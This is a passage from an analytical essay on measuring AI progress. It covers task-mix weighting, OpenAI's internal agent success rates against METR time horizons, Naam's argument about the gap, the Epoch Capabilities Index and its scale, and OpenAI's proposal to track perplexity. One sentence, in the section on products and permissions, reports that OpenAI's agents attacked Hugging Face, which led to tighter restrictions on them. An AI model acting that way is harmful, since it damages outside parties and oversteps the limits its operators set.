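| Benchmark | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 46% |
| Researcher A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 65% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 20% | 70% | 32% |

The agent is twice as reliable for A as for B, and the 46% average is not accurate for either. The average is also a poor guide to which improvements would help each of them. Raising the success rate for serving code from 25% to 45% would add 14 points for B and only 2 for A. Raising the rate for monitoring from 79% to 99% would add 14 points for A and 2 for B. Either change would add 7 points to the benchmark score.

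Gans wants AI providers to publish results by type of task so that organisations can reweight them to match their own mix of tasks. An organisation that knows its mix can also decide when to adopt a system, which weaknesses to fix and when to check its output. That seems right, but it only helps with unevenness between categories. A category such as "serving code" may still contain easy and impossible tasks that look alike.

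Gans's earlier paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, deals with these smaller holes. It represents the correct answers as a rough, randomly wandering line. The AI knows the line at scattered points and interpolates between them as well as possible. For a question at distance x from one known point, in a gap of length L, the standard formula for the expected squared error is

σ² · x(L − x) / L

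where σ² measures how rough the line is. The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and its average over the gap is σ²L/6. Long gaps are therefore worse, and users fall into them more often. Take one gap of length 1 and another of length 9, with σ² = 1. The average errors in the two gaps are 0.17 and 1.5, or 0.83 if we count the gaps equally. But if questions are spread evenly, nine in ten land in the long gap, and the average error per question is 1.37. Users can't see the gaps, only a general measure of quality.

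### What happens inside AI companies

OpenAI has published two reports on how well agents do the tasks its own researchers give them. For the September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify work sessions by outcome and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including project managers and people who build infrastructure.

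In that report, a task could count as successful even if a person had helped. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

In the November report, OpenAI estimated that success without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. For kinds of work other than the example above, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering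 technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

Fitting METR's curve to these percentages gives a rough time horizon. The calculation below assumes that every task has its group's middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
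| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of task that models can complete with 50% success inside OpenAI is growing almost as fast as METR's trend, but the length they can complete with 80% success is hardly growing. The 80% estimates are sensitive to small changes in the data because they extend the curve far beyond the two success rates that determine it. If the October success rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% length would be 24 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time would be under eight months. The 50% length would change by only six minutes.

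Google has published less. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says that some parts are becoming automated while people remain involved. Google also released a chart of its new model's success by task length, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Some employees doubt that the model's benchmark results match what it can do. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, a Czech article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says they were particularly concerned about programming, where the model had trouble building websites and apps. Others at Google thought the company had caught up with its rivals.

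### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, Naam puts numbers on the gap between these internal data and the benchmark trends. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. (It matches the 16 minutes in the table, but he got there by a different route.)

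Naam compares these lengths with what benchmarks would predict. METR has no reliable horizons for the newest models, so he estimates them from a statistical index of general capability, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. His estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% length increased much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

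The gap doesn't depend entirely on that rule of thumb. According to Naam, METR measured an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure, and later models should do better. The gap is similar at 50% success, where the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table.

If the gap between benchmarks and real work stays at a factor of 33, which is about five doublings, and horizons double every four months, real work would follow the benchmarks with a delay of about 20 months. Forecasters could add that delay to the benchmark trend. If the gap keeps growing, there is no fixed delay to add, and the benchmark trend becomes a poor guide to when AI could do any particular job.

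### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap comes from the people whose times define a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI groups its tasks by the estimated time "a human" would take, which doesn't specify how well that person knows the work. If the estimates assume one of OpenAI's own experts, a 16-minute OpenAI task could count as up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. The gap would then shrink from a factor of 33 to a little over 3, and the delay from 20 months to about seven. Naam is right that a factor of ten can't explain the whole gap, but it could explain most of it. Settling this would require having contractors like METR's attempt a sample of OpenAI's tasks.

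Success also means different things in the two kinds of data. In METR's tests, a program usually checks the result. OpenAI uses a classifier to judge whether an agent did what a researcher asked, and its November figures don't count a task as a success if the agent needed help. A researcher who can see an agent's work may step in to save time even when the agent would have recovered by itself, which doesn't happen in a benchmark. However, TechRadar reports that some of the work OpenAI's agents appear to finish still needs substantial correction, so counting it as successful would make the internal figures too high.

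A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but researchers choose which work to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may account for some of the improvement since March. For example, people could have learned which jobs agents do well and stopped giving them the others. Researchers who trust a model more may also give it harder work, which would make the improvement look smaller. In September, OpenAI said that its researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks.

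This second effect can hide progress completely. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 70% on routine tasks and from 20% to 30% on difficult ones, while the share of difficult tasks grows from a fifth to three fifths. The overall rate falls from 52% to 46%, although the agent has improved on both kinds of task. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of this distortion, because two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. This effect could explain part of the slow growth that Naam finds at 80%, but we can't tell how much from the available data.

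Finally, the internal data describe a product, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions and access to company systems. A model may be able to do a task that its product can't, for instance because the product lacks access to a database. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its research environments after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and the new restrictions may have made some tasks harder to finish, whatever the model's ability. Naam's adjustment allows for faulty tools but can't cover everything a better product would add. These limits count when judging what AI does for a company today, since the company has only the product, but they are a reason to treat the internal figures as a lower estimate of how close models are to superintelligence.

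### METR's evidence from messier work

METR's own experiments suggest that some of the gap would remain even without any of these differences. In 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from large open-source software projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed the passing attempts by hand, as a project's maintainers would, and found that none was ready to use. The attempts lacked adequate tests or documentation, or their code was hard to read.

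The tasks, model and tools were the same under both standards, so only the definition of success can explain the drop from 38% to zero. The passing attempts were still useful, since METR estimated that a person could fix one in under half an hour on average. But under the stricter standard, the agent had no measurable time horizon. Today's models are far stronger, and 18 tasks are too few to estimate how large the drop would be for them.

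The evidence therefore supports Naam's claim that benchmark horizons shouldn't be read as the length of job an AI can take over at work. His claim that the gap is widening has weaker support, because it relies on the 80% success threshold and on about four months of data from one company, whose researchers were changing what they delegated during that time. At 50% success, the company's figures from March to October fit a constant delay about as well as a growing one.

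## Statistical indices of general capability and their scales

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years before it saturates. A capability index covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Naam used such an index to estimate time horizons for models that METR hadn't reliably measured.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the main public example. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined about 40 benchmarks to compare about 200 models. According to the reference notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version, which included both internal and public benchmarks, in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

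### How the index joins benchmarks

Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different exams. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, solves it by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the theory to AI by treating each model as a student and each whole benchmark as one question:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · (C − D)))

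C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

Suppose Model A scores 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and Model B scores 88%. Solving the formula for C − D gives ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1 for A and ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2 for B, so B is about three units more capable than A. Suppose a third model, which never took the first benchmark, scores 50% on a second benchmark where B scores 27%. If the second benchmark's slope is also 1, the third model is about one unit above B and therefore about four units above A.

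Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Each model gets a range of plausible values, and its published ECI is the average of that range.

The meaning of a score depends heavily on the benchmark's slope. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, with ARC-AGI, the visual reasoning test discussed earlier. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

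| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Two models scoring 27% and 88% would therefore be 37 index points apart if the benchmark were WeirdML, but only 14 if it were ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only over a narrow range. Scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how far a model is from the benchmark's difficulty, so Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

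The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. If Epoch added ten to every capability and every difficulty, the formula would predict the same scores. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, it is meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

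The formula treats unevenness as noise. If a model scores 88% on a coding test and 27% on a vision test of equal difficulty and slope, the single capability value that fits best predicts about 57% on both, which is about 30 points too low for coding and 30 too high for vision. The result also depends on which tests the model has taken. Epoch acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

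### The frontier since 2023

The table below shows selected models that had the highest ECI of their type when they were released, based on Epoch AI data accessed on 1 September 2026. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
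| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (reasoning) | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (reasoning) | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (reasoning) | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If the faster trend continued, the best model in late November 2026 would score about 169, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175.

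Differences of a point or two mean little. In an earlier edition of the data, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in the September edition GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead. Epoch fits all the results jointly, so a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it.

The index is also the basis for a claim that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024, and growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Even after a penalty for the extra complexity, two lines fitted better than one, both in the original data and in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the penalty.

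### Whether one number is enough

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which they do. In 1904 Charles Spearman found the same pattern in children's scores on mental tests, and he extracted a common factor from the correlations, now known as *g*. Epoch says it is confident that ECI tracks a single underlying factor, though Ho and colleagues admit that reducing a model to one number is an oversimplification.

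Strong correlations between test scores don't show that a single ability underlies them. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus describes a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues in which separate mental processes help one another develop. Test scores in the model correlate just as Spearman found, although nothing in it corresponds to general intelligence.

AI scores also correlate simply because almost all of them have risen over time. If developers train each new release on more mathematics, coding and vision data, scores in all three will rise together even if none of these skills helps with the others.

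An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ten unrelated skills each improve by one unit a year, and models released at the same time differ randomly on each skill with a standard deviation of 0.3. Across four years of models, any two skills will have a correlation of about 0.94. If every pair among k tests has correlation r, the first common factor explains this share of the variation:

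(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

The share here is 94%. If researchers use only models from a single year, the correlation falls to 0.48 and the share to 53%, although the skills are just as unrelated as before. A high share is therefore weak evidence for a general ability unless the models are of similar age.

Models with the same score on the common factor can still have different strengths. Epoch AI has described benchmark scores as general capability plus "Claudiness", a second dimension named after Anthropic's models. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In Epoch's example, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model whose general score is five points higher.

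A general score can miss large differences between models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly identical ECI scores (150.0 and 149.97), but Opus 4.5's time horizon on METR's original suite was more than double GPT-5's. Estimating Opus 4.5's horizon from its ECI would have produced an error of a factor of two, which is a reason for caution about Naam's estimates for individual models.

### Why a common factor is compatible with jaggedness

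A strong common factor may seem to contradict the evidence that AI ability is jagged. But the factor describes how models differ from one another, whereas jaggedness describes how models differ from people. Both can be large at once, as in this invented example:

| | Coding test | Diagram-reading test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 6% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 20% |
| Model 3 | 80% | 50% |
| Average adult | 5% | 95% |

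One number per model fits the three models' scores almost perfectly. The models rank in the same order on both tests, and the formula accounts for their lower diagram scores by giving that test a higher difficulty. No single number fits the average adult, who scores below Model 1 on the coding test but above Model 3 on the diagram test.

An index fitted to models' scores therefore measures difficulty for AI. If every model fails a task any child can do, the index records a hard benchmark rather than a gap in the models' abilities. That gap can stay the same size while ECI rises, as long as the models' ranking doesn't change.

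No single ECI value marks the point at which AI reaches human level, let alone superintelligence, because people's position on the scale depends on the benchmark. On Epoch's curve for ARC-AGI, people's average score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 corresponds to an ECI of about 148, just below GPT-5. A mathematics exam like AIME would put most adults far below GPT-5.

Researchers can estimate several abilities for each model and each person instead of one. In multidimensional item response theory, a test might depend mostly on reasoning, mostly on vision, or on both, and a person can be strong in one and weak in the other. This places people and models on the same set of scales, but no longer gives a single ranking. It also requires more data. ECI uses only about 50 benchmarks, and most models have been tested on a minority of them, whereas a human test may have hundreds of questions and thousands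 of test-takers.

### What a point is worth

Even if one number is enough to rank models, it might not measure how far apart they are. Epoch describes its scale as linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Critics of capability scales argue that nothing in the data justifies this.

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation. It reliably ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which, but its steps aren't equal. As Notes from the Circus explains, corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. In 1997 the psychologist Joel Michell argued that his field had made a mistake by building intelligence tests that produced numbers without first establishing that intelligence comes in amounts that add up.

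In ECI, the steps come from the shape of the curve that turns scores into capability. Epoch uses the logistic curve, which is conventional, but other S-shaped curves also run from 0% to 100%. In the earlier example, the logistic curve made the step from 50% to 88% twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. Other curves give different answers:

| Curve | Size of the 50%–88% step relative to the 27%–50% step |
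|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 |
| Normal (from the bell curve) | 1.9 |
| One that approaches 100% quickly and 0% slowly | 1.4 |
| Its mirror image | 2.7 |

All four curves rank the models identically. Critics concede that changing the curve for every benchmark would barely change the overall results. Replacing ECI values with ranks also makes little difference, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97.

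Their more serious objection is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. On every benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% then has to represent about as much progress as a rise from 88% to 95%. That is doubtful when one benchmark consists of similar questions and another includes a few extremely hard ones. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another could then turn a steady trend into an acceleration, or the reverse, without contradicting any result.

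The points would have a clearer meaning if every benchmark had the same slope. An extra point would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, much as an extra Elo point in chess does for a player's odds against any opponent. ECI's slopes differ, so a gain of ten points multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

Even with equal slopes, the scale would measure the odds of answering test questions correctly, which can differ greatly from the ability the questions are supposed to test. The best chess programs, for example, essentially never lose to people, so their odds of winning are enormous. But much of that record comes from never making a clear mistake, and it would be odd to conclude that the programs are millions of times better at chess.

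Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence is more theoretical but has the same problem. It gives more weight to simpler tasks, but how simple a task is depends on the choice of reference computer. Notes from the Circus recounts a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter showing that changing the reference computer can reorder the agents, and can even give a near-top ranking to an agent that does nothing.

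This argument is a strong objection to treating ECI points as amounts of intelligence, but a weaker one to using the index at all. A ranking is enough to tell whether a new model is ahead of its rivals. A scale can also be useful for forecasting if a straight-line trend on it keeps predicting later results, whether or not each point represents an equal gain in intelligence. Claims about acceleration are the most vulnerable, because they compare the sizes of earlier and later gains.

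### The same problem with time horizons

This objection also applies to time horizons when they are used to measure ability. A task that takes twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice the ability, even though time has a true zero and two hours is exactly twice as long as one.

On METR's January 2026 suite, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute step between them would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On ECI, the same step is 5 points, compared with 24 points between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

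Opus 4.6 is an extreme case because its horizon is so uncertain, and at 80% success the step is only about 40% as large as all previous progress combined. But the same problem appears in earlier, better-measured results. On the original suite, the horizon rose from 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 to 289 for Opus 4.5, an increase larger than all previous progress combined. This happens whenever a quantity more than doubles, so a linear reading would make each such step look like the largest advance in AI so far.

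One explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A beginner might need weeks of study to answer an exam question that a maths graduate answers in an hour, but few would say the graduate is hundreds of times better at maths. METR found that its staff were about ten times faster than outside professionals on tasks from its own code, which also suggests that modest differences in knowledge produce large differences in time. If so, steady gains in ability would lead to exponential growth in time horizons.

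METR's results fit this explanation. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the share of tasks passed on the original suite rose from 36% to 75%, while the horizon doubled nearly six times. Each doubling therefore corresponded to a gain of about seven percentage points. A chart of the share of tasks passed looks much like a chart of the logarithm of the horizon.

The straight line of ECI scores and the steep curve of METR's horizons may therefore show the same trend on different scales. Naam's rule of thumb of five ECI points per doubling of the horizon matches what Epoch found when it launched the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's trend.

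The horizon is still just as useful for questions about time. A company that wants to know whether AI can finish week-long programming tasks needs to know when the horizon reaches a week, even if nobody can say whether that means twice the intelligence. Employers also pay for work by the hour, so longer tasks may be worth more.

### Whether progress really sped up in 2024

The acceleration in ECI could be partly an artefact of new benchmarks. Around the time it began, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers were training reasoning models to improve. If these tests gave those skills more weight in the index, ECI would have risen faster even if no individual ability had improved faster.

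Suppose reasoning improves by 10 points a year and vision by 4. An index that weights them equally rises by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of reasoning to 90%, the index rises by 9.4 points a year, so progress appears 34% faster.

This simple model also limits how much a tilt can explain. Raising the weight of reasoning from 50% to 90% can never speed up the index by more than 1.8 times, even if vision doesn't improve at all. Epoch's central estimate is 1.85 times. A tilt could therefore account for all of the acceleration only if the mix of benchmarks changed very sharply or the true speed-up is near the lower end of Epoch's interval. (While the mix is changing, the index can also jump once because models are already better at the skill that gains weight.)

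Critics support their explanation by noting that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, which they would expect if newer tests match what separates newer models. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the formula already allows for different slopes, so steeper benchmarks don't inflate ECI by themselves. Newer tests could also be steeper because their questions are more alike.

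Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures by fitting eight kinds of trend to each and testing how well they predicted results left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these best, with growth two to three times faster for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted them nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

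These three measures are less independent than they seem. The mathematics index contains only one benchmark from before 2024, and that benchmark's slope is 30% to 40% lower than the slopes of the later ones. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks, which probably separate models more sharply because a small gain in reliability on each step adds up over many steps. As models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, their measured progress could have sped up without any change in the underlying trend.

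In METR's results, Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon would have been about 25% lower if it had passed all the short tasks it failed. The extra successes would make the fitted curve steeper, so it would cross 50% at a shorter task length. This odd result suggests one curve doesn't describe both short and long tasks well.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. This fits the artefact explanation, because WeirdML is one benchmark whose content didn't shift toward reasoning halfway through the series. Epoch suggests another possible reason, which is that recent training hasn't focused on WeirdML's conditions, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

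*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into the time people would need. Whether progress appears to speed up or slow down depends on where the series is split. The horizon doubled every 5.3 months from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later, then every 4.6 months until Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which suggests a slight acceleration. Splitting the series at o1-preview, its first reasoning model, suggests a slowdown instead, with a doubling time of 3.8 months before it and 6.5 months after. Neither comparison is reliable, because GPT-4's horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 51 minutes.

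Part of Epoch's case depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching the scale can't change. GPT-4.5, the last major non-reasoning model in the data, came out in February 2025 and has an ECI of 137.6. The reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, has an ECI of 142.7. Reasoning models were better on these benchmarks, even if we can't say exactly how much faster progress became.

The evidence therefore supports a real speed-up in mathematics and programming more strongly than a general speed-up in AI ability. Epoch's report notes that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in fields where software can check the answers, and that the speed-up may be less general than its headline figures suggest. Its explanation for WeirdML also supports this, because a speed-up that disappears under unfamiliar test conditions isn't fully general.

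This matters for using the index as an alarm. Ho and colleagues hope that a sudden rise in capability scores could reveal that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and in their simulations they could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months. But the simulated data follow their formula. In real data, a wave of new benchmarks could cause a false alarm or hide a real acceleration. Researchers could reduce this risk by running old and new models on the same new tests, including tests of work that software can't easily check. Testing the older models, if they are still available, would also help settle what happened in 2024.

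## Prediction error as a measure of progress

Every measure so far depends on someone's choice of tasks, and a new set of tasks can change the trend. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that needs no tasks. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for tracking how well a model predicts the next token of text or code it hasn't seen. OpenAI published its models' results on this measure going back to GPT-3.5, and it wants developers to agree on limits based partly on it.

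### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*, uses the phrase "The sky is" as an example. An untrained model might give "blue" a probability of 0.001%, which is an error of 11.5. If training raises the probability to 50%, the error falls to 0.69.

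Cross-entropy loss is the average error over a text of N tokens:

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and the model predicts it from all the tokens before it. Perplexity is e^L, so L is also called log-perplexity. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% to the correct tokens in a three-token text. The errors are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is 1.03 and the perplexity is 2.81. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.81 equally likely tokens.

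Developers have to hold the text out of the training data, because a model could otherwise score well from memory. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The company tests the base model, which is the model after pretraining, when it learns to predict a vast body of text, and before reinforcement learning and other later training.

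### OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5

The table shows the approximate values in OpenAI's essay and the abilities that Pachocki associates with each. The second and third columns assume natural logarithms. The third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model and abilities |
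|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | below 2.23 | over 45% | recent models: "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | a recent model: groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | future models: further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

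OpenAI's chart covers the years between GPT-4 and the recent models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, points out that the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from an improvement with the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is huge, and there is a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation.

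### Why it might outlast benchmarks

Pachocki's main argument is that AI developers mostly draw on latent abilities that a model acquires in pretraining and that later training brings out. For example, GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning before developers trained models specifically to do it. He describes a pretrained model as a compressor because a token that the model predicts with probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to store. GPT-3.5's loss corresponds to 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 1.10 bits per token.

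Later training would depend on the base model because a model learns very little from reinforcement learning on problems it almost never solves. When these problems have a right answer, the model may produce tens of thousands of tokens and then receive only one piece of feedback, whether it succeeded. Patel shows that this result carries the most information when the model succeeds about half the time. By his formula, an attempt provides up to one bit at a success rate of 50%, but only about 0.01 bits at a success rate of one in a thousand. A modest improvement in a base model that almost never solves a kind of problem could therefore make such training effective, and an ability would then seem to appear suddenly.

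Pachocki also expects the loss to stay informative after benchmarks saturate. By GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the loss can keep falling as long as the text contains patterns the model hasn't learned to predict.

The formula has remained useful for longer than the test data, however. GPT-2 set its records on older datasets, and Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. His series therefore starts at GPT-3.5. Developers may have to change the data again if they train future models on different material, and they would then need a way to link the old and new series.

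The loss also has a floor, but nobody knows what it is. Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, such as an arbitrary variable name. Cross-entropy is the sum of this inherent uncertainty and the model's avoidable error, and only the avoidable error can fall. For OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 15% if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor even though each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence.

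As with the other scales, equal drops in loss therefore don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not proportional to it.

### The years when it barely moved

The long flat stretch is the most serious evidence against using loss as a general measure of progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models improved greatly on METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index. Someone tracking only loss would have concluded that little was happening. Mowshowitz takes the chart as a sign that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

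Pachocki acknowledges that his theory has a weakness, because step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. He can reply that the ability was latent in GPT-4 all along, but this makes his theory hard to test, since any new ability would then fit it, whether the ability appeared as the loss fell or later training brought it out while the loss stayed flat. To separate the effects of pretraining and later training, researchers would need to give several base models the same later training and see how well the base models' losses predict the results.

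Part of the flat stretch may also be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The new tokeniser has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it can often split the same text into fewer tokens. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokeniser and 950 with the new one. GPT-4's total error on the file would be 910. A newer model with the same total error would have a loss of 910 / 950, or 0.96, and would look worse than GPT-4 although it predicts the file equally well. If OpenAI made no correction, the chart could understate progress in pretraining after GPT-4.

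Mowshowitz relays a broader worry from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. Every model predicts the same snapshot, so a few odd files would affect them all, and the effects would partly cancel out in comparisons. But a small sample of one company's code could still be unrepresentative, and the loss could fall because later models trained on more code like it.

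### Comparing developers

Tokenisers are also an obstacle to comparing one company's models with another's. In *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, Lambert warns that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary. One remedy is to divide the total error by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser:

bits per byte = total error / (ln 2 · number of bytes)

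If the file in the earlier example is 4,000 bytes long, both models get 0.33 bits per byte.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's data, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft could compare the two directly because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's private evaluation set. Suleyman called that access a special case and said that other developers would need different datasets and might need to report bits per byte.

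This is apparently the model described in Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), whose pretraining Microsoft announced in October. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia processors. Later training was still under way at the time of the announcement. A loss is therefore available before anyone can test the finished model, which is an advantage for a measure meant to give early warning.

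Comparing the two models could also test Pachocki's theory. If base models with similar losses have similar potential, Microsoft's finished model should be able to reach roughly the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the base models or from how the two companies trained them afterward.

### What the average hides

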